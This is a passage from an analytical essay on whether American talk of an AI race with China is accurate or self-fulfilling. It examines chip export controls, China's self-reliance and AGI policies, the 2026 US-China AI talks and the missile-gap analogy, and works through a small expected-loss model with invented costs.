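The evidence supports some kinds of race much better than others. Both governments want to use AI in their armed forces. According to Just Security, their 2025 plans show that each also sees itself as racing for market share and influence over technical standards. A race to AGI is more doubtful. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent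 on racing to superintelligence".

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Part of the gap is due to American chip controls and China's shortage of capital, so lower Chinese spending is poor evidence that China is less ambitious about AI.

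Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so in 2024. He could answer that if the lead matters as much as he thinks, it would be foolish to wait for proof that China is racing. This is close to Copeland's argument that a state must prepare for what another state may want later. That argument gives the United States a reason to hurry, but it isn't evidence that China was already racing.

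### China as an opposite

Some versions of the race framing also describe what kind of country China is. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on the idea of a "clash of civilizations" between East and West. She says this presents China and the United States as separate and opposed cultures, which rules out more peaceful alternatives. She also connects such talk to the old "Yellow Peril" fear that Asians would overrun or control the West, now with better technology.

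Herman's article fits her description. He writes that China wants to replace liberal societies with a totalitarian template, including "a new definition of what it is to be human", and that America has never faced such an opponent. Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the State Department, gave an even plainer example in 2019 when she said that China would be America's first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". Her claim overlooks Japan, which fought the United States in the Second World War.

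Other advocates object to China's government rather than its culture. Amodei's strategy assumes that authoritarian countries could change and join the democracies, though only on the democracies' terms. People who attribute hostility to Chinese civilisation assume that American conduct can't make it better or worse, while those who think China could change have a reason to ask what might change it. McInerney's account therefore seems right about part of the rhetoric, but it would be unfair to apply it to everyone who speaks of a race.

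### Policies that do not fit the framing

The Trump administration's decisions on chip exports suggest that American leaders had some doubt that they were in a race for survival, since otherwise they would presumably not sell their opponent the means to win. In April 2025 the administration effectively stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, by requiring export licences. In July, the month of the AI Action Plan, it decided to let sales resume. In December it agreed to allow exports of the much more powerful H200.

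Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* attributes the H200 decision to a belief that controlled sales can preserve American leadership, while critics think the decision weakens the country's advantage in computing. Phenomenal World (2025) links the broader policy change to American companies' search for new markets, and adds that the chip controls may have spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it. Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. A defender of the policy could reply that the sales make sense if the race is for market share, but the race framing would then fit nearly any policy, and other governments could infer little from it about what Washington will do next.

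A speaker on the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* suggested that American race talk is more "a rationalization" of policy than a motive for it. That seems too sweeping for the 2022 controls, because their designers had already argued for them in similar terms. It is more plausible for data centres and deregulation, which the companies wanted anyway.

In the autumn of 2026 the government turned back towards restriction. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many developers do it and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered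 distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was only one of several reasons. The accusation is compatible with describing AI as a race, but it makes China look more like a cheat than a fast competitor.

Then, from 19 November, the Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using these centres to get around the controls on imports. The administration had moved from allowing sales of better chips to China to limiting the chips Chinese companies could rent, and had spoken of a race throughout. In Wendt's terms, it seems to have treated China more as a rival than as an enemy, since a government that thought China rejected its right to exist would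 be unlikely to have approved the H200 sales.

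## How China has read the race framing and responded

In Wendt's account, a state responds to what it thinks the other side believes. How Chinese officials, strategists and companies interpreted American words and measures therefore matters more here than what Americans intended.

China's response could have any of the three explanations that apply to a rival's arms build-up. For AI, they lead to different expectations.

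| Explanation | What China's policies should look like | What China should do if American pressure eases |
|---|---|---|
| Aims held all along | They began before the race framing and changed little because of it | Carry on much as before |
| A spiral with constant aims | They sped up after American restrictions | Slow down, perhaps after a delay |
| Changed aims | They include goals that earlier plans lacked | Keep pursuing the new goals, even at a cost |

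### Self-reliance before the race framing

China wanted to make its own advanced technology long before Americans began talking about an AI race. In its 2006 science plan, the State Council set a target of cutting dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less by 2020. In 2014 the government created a national fund for the chip industry. In May 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries. The plan set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials by 2025.

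The AI plan of July 2017 extended this thinking to AI. It acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Washington first restricted chip exports to the whole country in 2022, so those controls cannot have given China the aim of making its own chips, an aim that fits the first explanation.

But an aim that predates the race framing can still be partly a response to American treatment. During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from China, and in 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts. In 2015 the American government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China unveiled a faster machine that ran on Chinese processors, although Chinese engineers had been developing them for years. Chinese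 leaders may have learned from such episodes that foreign suppliers are unreliable. If so, they had partly formed their aim in encounters before the AI contest, and any effects of the race framing have to be found in changes since about 2017.

Official language is a poor guide to such changes. When American officials attacked Made in China 2025 during the 2018 trade war, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning the plan but continued the policies.

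### What military writers saw in the United States

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, offers the most systematic evidence of how Chinese strategists regarded American AI. It covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, 140 in all, published between 1988 and 2022. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The study combines a reading of all the articles with software analysis of how often particular words appear and which words appear next to "USA".

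Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The earliest, from 1988, described American decision-support software and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few others on the subject appeared until 2015 and 2016, when interest rose quickly. The rise followed the Pentagon's announcement in late 2014 of its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead with new technologies such as AI. It also followed the later victory of Google's AlphaGo at Go and the publication of two White House reports on AI policy.

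These events alarmed the Chinese writers. An engineer at a state-owned electronics company wrote that the Americans wanted to widen the gap with potential opponents and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University warned that an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, because it might not have time to during a war. The writers also admired the American efforts, and foreign analysts noticed that China's 2017 plan resembled the American documents of 2016, from its main objectives to its policy details. According to the study, Americans worried about losing the race, whereas Chinese writers hoped to narrow the gap.

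This looks like a spiral in which the writers' aims stayed constant. They wanted a modern army throughout, and American progress made them feel that they had less time to build one. The spiral may not have involved a misunderstanding, since many of them saw the Third Offset Strategy as an attempt to preserve an advantage over China and Russia, which is how Pentagon officials explained it. Van Evera would call such a spiral a tragedy rather than a mistake. The writers were also reacting to a military strategy, a computer program and two government reports, and speeches about a race seem to have played little part.

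The sample probably exaggerates the alarm, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it, although two writers warned in 2022 that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Chinese officers who want a bigger budget also have good reason to cite American advances, just as American officers cite Chinese ones. The articles stop in 2022, so they contain very little about how strategists reacted to the chip controls of that October.

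### How officials, commentators and companies read American intentions

In March 2023, five months after the controls, Xi Jinping told political advisers in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were practising "containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. Chinese leaders had usually avoided naming the United States in such complaints.

*What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), a column by a senior People's Daily editor in the party-run Global Times, goes further, arguing that Americans who worry about Chinese military AI reveal their own "aggressive intentions". It compares the restrictions on China to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries, and predicts that the current restrictions will fail in the same way.

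The column fits poorly with Wendt's principle of reflected appraisals. If China were coming to see itself as Americans see it, its commentators should accept the role of challenger, but this one rejects it. He calls China a defensive power and concludes that its accuser is the dangerous one. Two governments can become enemies this way without either coming to see itself as the other does. However, the column shows only what the party was willing to publish, and its leaders may hold a more complicated view in private.

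Companies had more practical worries. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. He was describing the ban as an obstacle to goals he already had.

Some Chinese scholars criticise the race framing itself. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that it obscures how far AI development still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders. Xiao also argues that the framing rewards speed, so companies and governments share less information about risks, and that it creates mistrust, because officials who think in terms of a race will read even a precaution as an offensive move. Xiao is especially concerned that if an AI system malfunctions and damages something in the other country, a suspicious government may mistake the accident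 for an attack.

Xiao argues that the race framing feeds a spiral by changing how each side interprets the other, but does not claim that it has changed what China wants. The argument suits Beijing, which would like Washington to lift its controls. That does not make it wrong, and Xiao proposes modest remedies, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing.

There is one report of the framing affecting a debate inside China. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

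Foreign words could thus weaken one side of a domestic debate even if nobody changes their mind. But the report rests on a single unnamed person, and a Chinese advocate of safety rules who wants Americans to tone down their language has reason to stress the harm it does. Those advocates also had not lost the argument in public. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for global solidarity to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. The remark may still be accurate about private discussions, such as those about whether Chinese developers should ever slow down.

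### The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They say most of its influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they would welcome it. The leaders want companies throughout the economy to use AI so that the country can depend less on cheap exports. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption and showed no sign of starting a Manhattan Project for AGI.

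The main instrument for this is the State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer notes that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that it resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading internet services through the economy. On AGI, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which sounds less ambitious.

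China's actions support the same conclusion. The government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI on the American model. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the party is still asking, as it did six years ago, what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and a government can value such technologies highly without believing that the first country to have them will dominate the world.

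All of this fits a China whose aims have stayed the same, but much of it would also fit a country that wanted AGI and lacked the means to pursue it as American companies do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. We can't tell from this what China would build if it had the chips.

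People also disagree about what a race to AGI would look like. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Someone who believes this would invest in robots, and an American analyst looking for giant data centres might miss that effort.

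Chinese executives speak more openly about AGI than their government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was now certain but only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an NBC News report from that October on the spread of such talk as evidence against their view.

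Superintelligence may be a new aim for these companies, but hostile treatment is unlikely to have caused them to adopt it. Leaders in their industry announced the same goal years earlier, and Wendt accepts that actors also acquire aims by imitating those who seem successful. The Chinese state may have become interested in AGI in a similar way. The Politburo first called for attention to general AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably did more than American speeches to prompt that interest.

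Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Sheehan seem right that the Chinese state was not racing to AGI when they wrote. But their evidence comes mostly from 2025 and early 2026 and may be becoming dated. By the autumn of 2026 Xi was telling Trump that AI must always remain under human control, which suggests he saw it as more than a general-purpose technology like electricity.

### Chips after the controls

China's spending on chips has grown with American pressure. The national chip fund began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The government added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019, a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, and a third of 344 billion in 2024, after Washington had extended controls to the whole country. China's economy also grew over the decade, and the second and third funds would probably have come eventually. Still, the timing suggests that leaders pursued an old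 aim with more urgency.

American pressure briefly eased in July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden "back doors", and officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid it. The episode came close to testing whether fear alone explained China's behavior. If it had, China might have been expected to buy the chips and relax a little.

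The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had looked for ways to discourage purchases of American chips partly because of a remark by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Lutnick had said on television that the United States would not sell China its best chips, but wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources. American statements are rarely linked so directly to a Chinese decision.

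Even so, the decision doesn't show that Chinese aims had changed. Leaders who had wanted Chinese chips since 2014 may have welcomed an excuse to push companies towards them. Washington had already cut off the H20 once that year, so Beijing could see that it might do so again. Lutnick then said the sales were meant to make China dependent. Fear of relying on a supplier that might cut it off is enough to explain why China refused. The episode suggests that a race for market share may sound no more reassuring to Beijing than a military one, since its aim is to make China dependent.

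Chinese companies did not all share their government's priorities, and many preferred Nvidia's chips. China's push for independence in chips is a considerable burden, and much of it falls on companies. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres. China has made some progress in replacing Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the news site TechNode. But Epoch AI points out that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

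### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the ministry expected most AI technology to stay freely exportable and said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

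The draft is the strongest sign that China may be hardening its position. Rendall and colleagues had noted that the two countries did not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the draft moves China a step closer to them. It came five weeks after the American accusations about distillation and a month before Xi and Trump were due to meet, so it could be retaliation or a bargaining chip.

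China had used this instrument before. In 2020, when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, it restricted exports of the kind of recommendation algorithm the app uses. The ministry has also exempted technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promised simpler licensing for future open-source exports. If China's new aim were to hold America back, it would probably not have exempted models that American companies can download for free. More likely, China now has technology worth protecting and is copying a method the United States has used against it. That fits a spiral better than a change of aims, though this interpretation could change if officials remove the exemptions from the final list.

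### The AI talks of 2026

In May 2026, while both governments were tightening controls, the Wall Street Journal reported that they were also considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Bessent seemed an unlikely choice because he had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

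The US met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal. Xi then came to Washington on a state visit and called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Trump did so to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders still agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

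ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the new name, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept using the old one. The disagreement is fairly trivial, but it means that "superintelligence" in an American document of late 2026 may refer to any kind of AI.

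Chinese officials promoted their own phrase for relations with the United States. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue followed an American model and marked a change in China's position, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that the dialogue was part of a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Xi used the phrase when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for such a relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

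This resembles altercasting, since China was treating the United States as a partner in stability and inviting it to behave like one. Bessent had been cooler nine days before the meeting, saying that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would compete for supremacy in AI while cooperating on its risks. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

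After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go well beyond Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting records Xi's more general wish that AI always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or the testing of models.

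Xi's position in 2026 fits an aim that China already held, since the Chinese government had expressed this wish in nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. A sceptic will add that the country in second place has an interest in safeguards that might slow down the country in first. Both explanations could be true, because a government that fears both losing control of AI and falling behind would ask for such safeguards.

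The talks count against the idea that China had already become an enemy in Wendt's sense. The new American licensing rule for chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expected the rule to strain relations, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and agreed to further work. In Kydd's terms, though, none of this was a costly signal. A dialogue and an emergency line commit China to very little, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while they still had missiles pointed at each other. China would reveal more about its intentions by sharing test results or giving prompt warning of an accident at one of its own companies.

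## Whether race framing could create a hostile rival, and what that would mean for policy

Several writers have argued that American talk of an AI race could produce the rival it describes. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Describing AI as a race changes what the American government does.
2. Chinese leaders notice, and take both the words and the policies as hostile.
3. China's aims change as a result. It comes to want to weaken or dominate the United States, and does not merely adopt new tactics for staying safe.
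4. Americans take China's new conduct as proof that the race was real, and race harder.

A more modest version describes a spiral in which China speeds up only out of fear, not because its aims have changed. Writers on AI rarely distinguish the two versions, and most of what they say supports only the modest one.

Both versions also fit Merton's definition only if the description was false at first. That is plausible for a race to AGI, but much less so for competition over markets and military AI.

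### Who has made the argument

Warnings about race framing are almost as old as the framing itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of running one. They worried that safety could be neglected and conflict could become more likely. They finished the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, and accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy. Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms race framing "wrong and counterproductive", although they agreed that China's strengths in AI should seriously concern Americans.

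Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that AI companies were directing the race framing at officials in Washington, but that China was hearing it too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to catch up. If they thought they could not, they might try to stop everyone from advancing, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Each side's efforts would then give the other a reason for its own.

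That "if" is important because Werner does not try to show that Chinese leaders had accepted the premise. The Chinese retaliation she lists, such as restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, both used to make chips, was a response to American trade restrictions, so it is evidence about the effect of policies rather than words.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction, which people promote almost entirely in the West and often for their own benefit. But he finds the fear behind it plausible, that AI could one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. His co-author Lu writes in Transformer that the fiction is dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about who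 promotes the story, and how little it resembles Chinese thinking, supports the claim that it was false at first, but a forecast that China will change needs a different kind of evidence.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", their word for a self-fulfilling belief. They think it creates a security dilemma in which every round of investment is new evidence that the competition is real. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on China's aims changing. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also warn that the framing could become self-fulfilling. One of them, Verity Harding, thinks competition over AI is inevitable but objects to treating it as an arms race.

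In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues gave a cautious version of this argument. They doubt that China is racing now, but write that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. The only source they cite for this claim is Werner's article, which made it conditionally.

| Claim | Support that these writers offer |
|---|---|
| The framing changes American policy | Speeches, lobbying and official documents (Abiri, Transformer, Arbel and Tokson) |
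| Chinese leaders take it as hostile | Retaliation against trade restrictions (Werner); one Chinese participant's complaint (Transformer) |
| China's aims change | A conditional argument that China would try to catch up (Werner, whom Rendall and colleagues cite) |
| The change confirms the framing | Reasoning about feedback (Werner, Arbel and Tokson) |

Some of the best evidence about American policy comes from the military. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into various systems and said that speed would win the military AI race. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Hegseth thus gave the race as a reason to accept a particular danger. A Chinese planner would have reason to respond to that order even if he ignored every speech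 about a race.

Abiri finds similar reasoning in civilian policy and calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the arms race narrative weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. Companies wanted lighter regulation anyway, so it is hard to say how much the narrative contributed.

If Werner's condition came true, China's leaders would have adopted an American belief about what AI can do, and they would race to avoid subjugation, which they already wanted to avoid. This would not be the change Wendt describes, which requires them to come to see themselves as America's enemy and want what enemies want. The writers on AI offer almost no evidence of such a change, and China's long-standing aims explain most of what its government has done so far.

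### How talk could matter without changing aims

Babic and Wong (2026) compare competition over AI to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, and both would rather have the stag. But a hunter who expects the other to wander off should go after a rabbit, so the hunt has two stable outcomes, and the hunters' expectations help determine which one occurs. Babic and Wong think that for the United States and China, the stag includes the benefits of trade and the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

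The benign states in Kydd's game cooperate only if their trust is at least 50 percent. If several years of race talk lowered each government's trust from 60 to 40 percent, both would race and end up worse off, although neither had changed its aims. This seems a better explanation of how words could do harm than a change in identities, because it requires words to have a much smaller effect.

Dropping the race framing works only if both governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning. If each most wants to win, both will race no matter what they hear. Katja Grace, on the AI Impacts blog, points out that many people can be building AI very fast even when going fast isn't the best selfish move. The argument "we have to race because they are racing" holds only if going fast is the best selfish move.

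Whether the race framing is accurate depends on how much the winner gains and for how long. Arbel and Tokson think the gains would be small and temporary because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in some technologies, such as the machines that make the most advanced chips, last for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and skills that are hard to copy.

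Aschenbrenner could reply that a short lead is enough if the leader can use it to disarm everyone else. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would mean conquering or permanently threatening another great power, and that officials who mean this by "winning" should admit it. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that such a victory is impossible. A government that thinks it possible will think the stag hunt describes its situation poorly.

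### Whether the competition would have happened anyway

The main rival explanation is that the United States and China would compete over AI even if no one called it a race. Kot (2025) develops this explanation in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* using the idea of dual-use distinguishability, or how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. If they cannot tell, they have to treat civilian progress as possible military progress, which worsens the security dilemma.

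Earlier research had mostly looked for this ambiguity in the technology itself. Kot also considers how far private companies in the country that possesses it have to serve the state, and how closely that country's civilian and military industries are connected. Suppose a Chinese company wants American chips to develop software for delivery drones. If the company could refuse a request from the army, and the army bought its software from separate suppliers, an American official might approve the sale. If neither is true, selling chips to the company may amount to supplying the army.

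Since the 1990s, American policy had been to allow exports for civilian use and refuse those that would significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Kot argues that American officials found this distinction harder to apply as the Chinese state built closer ties with companies and Xi tried to combine civilian and military industry. They put more and more Chinese organisations on a restricted list, and in October 2022 they began restricting exports to the whole country.

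The timing supports Kot's account, because the difficulty he describes arose long before officials called AI a race. Washington might well have adopted the chip controls without the framing. But his account also leaves some room for the framing to matter. An official who already believes in a race will probably see more danger in an ambiguous company, and Kot calls the competition partly "a story of perception and misperception". He also warns that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory. Most importantly, he is explaining American policy, so his theory challenges the claim that the framing produced that policy but has much less bearing on how the policy affects Chinese aims.

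If Kot is right, milder American language would achieve little by itself. Beijing could provide part of the remedy by letting outsiders check that China's civilian companies were independent of its army, but the Communist Party seems very unlikely to agree to that.

A simpler explanation is that the rivalry produces the race language. Two governments that already quarrel over Taiwan and trade will probably quarrel over AI as well. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the AI race to intensify amid this broader competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees one barely controlled race between companies and another between the superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. On this view, changing the language would leave the causes of the rivalry in place.

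Separating the effect of words from that of policy requires cases in which the two moved in opposite directions. The resumed H20 sales are close to such a case, because American policy had eased but Lutnick's remark reportedly helped turn Chinese officials against the chips. Words may therefore have some effect of their own, at least on tactics.

### The missile gap

American leaders have armed before against a Soviet lead that did not exist. In the late 1950s, many of their experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. The American army and navy had disagreed with the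 higher estimates, but those in charge sidelined both services.

The United States went on to build more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built faster and had more by the early 1970s, about a decade after Americans had feared such a gap. The American build-up surely gave Soviet leaders a reason for theirs, but Khrushchev had already wanted a large missile force, and he had encouraged the original mistake by boasting of missiles he did not have. The two countries were also enemies before any of this. The case therefore supports the modest version of the argument, in which a false belief speeds up an arms race without changing what either side wants.

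The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a build-up poorly suited to a state's situation "suboptimal arming". AI may make this mistake easier to make. Satellite photographs helped settle the argument about missiles, but a photograph of a data centre shows little about what the models inside can do. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that others might spend heavily trying to match it.

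### How large the effect would have to be

Suppose the United States has to choose between racing and restraint without knowing whether China is hostile. The following costs are invented.

| | If the rival is hostile | If the rival is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 6 | 4 |
| Restraint | 10 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that China is hostile whatever the United States does. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 from racing and 0.7 × 10 = 7 from restraint, so racing is the better choice.

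If restraint would lower the chance of hostility to 40 percent, while racing would leave it at 70, restraint has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and becomes the better choice. The two policies have equal expected losses when restraint lowers the chance to 54 percent, so restraint is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of hostility by more than 16 percentage points. Evidence that American conduct has some effect on China would not be enough to justify restraint, because racing would still have the lower expected loss if the effect were ten points.

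The effect has to be larger if the government starts out more pessimistic.

| Chance of hostility if the United States races | Average cost of racing | Chance of hostility at which restraint costs the same | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.0 | 50 percent | None |
| 60 percent | 5.2 | 52 percent | 8 points |
| 70 percent | 5.4 | 54 percent | 16 points |
| 90 percent | 5.8 | 58 percent | 32 points |

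Two officials could therefore agree that restraint would reduce the chance of hostility by 20 percentage points and still disagree about policy, because one puts the chance without restraint at 60 percent and the other puts it at 90 percent.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that racing may look like a good bet until one considers how other countries will react. Defenders of racing then have to claim that it remains the best bet even after those reactions. They may be right, but both they and their critics need to estimate how large the reactions would be.

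The size of the losses matters as much as the probabilities. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might put the loss from restraint towards a hostile rival at 20. Restraint would then have to bring the chance of hostility below 27 percent, which few policies could do.

Rendall and colleagues stress that developers in a hurry could lose control of AI altogether. Suppose this danger adds 3 to the cost of racing in both columns. Racing then costs 8.4 and restraint still costs 7, so restraint is better even if it has no effect on China. A person can therefore oppose the race without accepting the constructivist account. This calculation slightly understates the cost of restraint, since a hostile China racing alone might also lose control of its AI. If that possibility added 2 to the cost of restraint towards a hostile rival, the two policies would again cost the same.

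### Proposals and the danger of exploitation

The easiest proposal to carry out is to change the language. Arbel and Tokson propose that Americans aim for leadership in AI that is useful, reliable and safe, and Xiao asks whether the leading nations can turn competition into cooperation. In the invented example, if milder language without a change in policy lowered the chance of hostility from 70 to 65 percent, the cost of racing would fall only from 5.4 to 5.3. Even that small reduction would be worthwhile if it took little effort. But Chinese leaders might dismiss friendly words that came with new chip controls, or take them for deception.

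The larger benefit of dropping the race framing may be domestic. Arbel and Tokson argue that people who stop asking who will finish first can again consider agreements on military AI or a slower pace of development. It is less clear whether politicians will give up the framing, since a better metaphor would not remove the domestic pressures to compete. In the Bennett School of Public Policy anthology, the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how such pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does.

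Under Werner's proposal for limited reassurance, other countries, including adversaries, would get controlled access to the most advanced models on secure hardware and help building their own skills and computing power. She does not want China to reach parity, and she believes AI is too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage. Her plan would be difficult for both sides. If China is hostile, it could use the access to copy American models, as American agencies say Chinese companies already do. A service that Washington could switch off would also do little to reassure China, which avoided H20 chips partly for fear of dependence.

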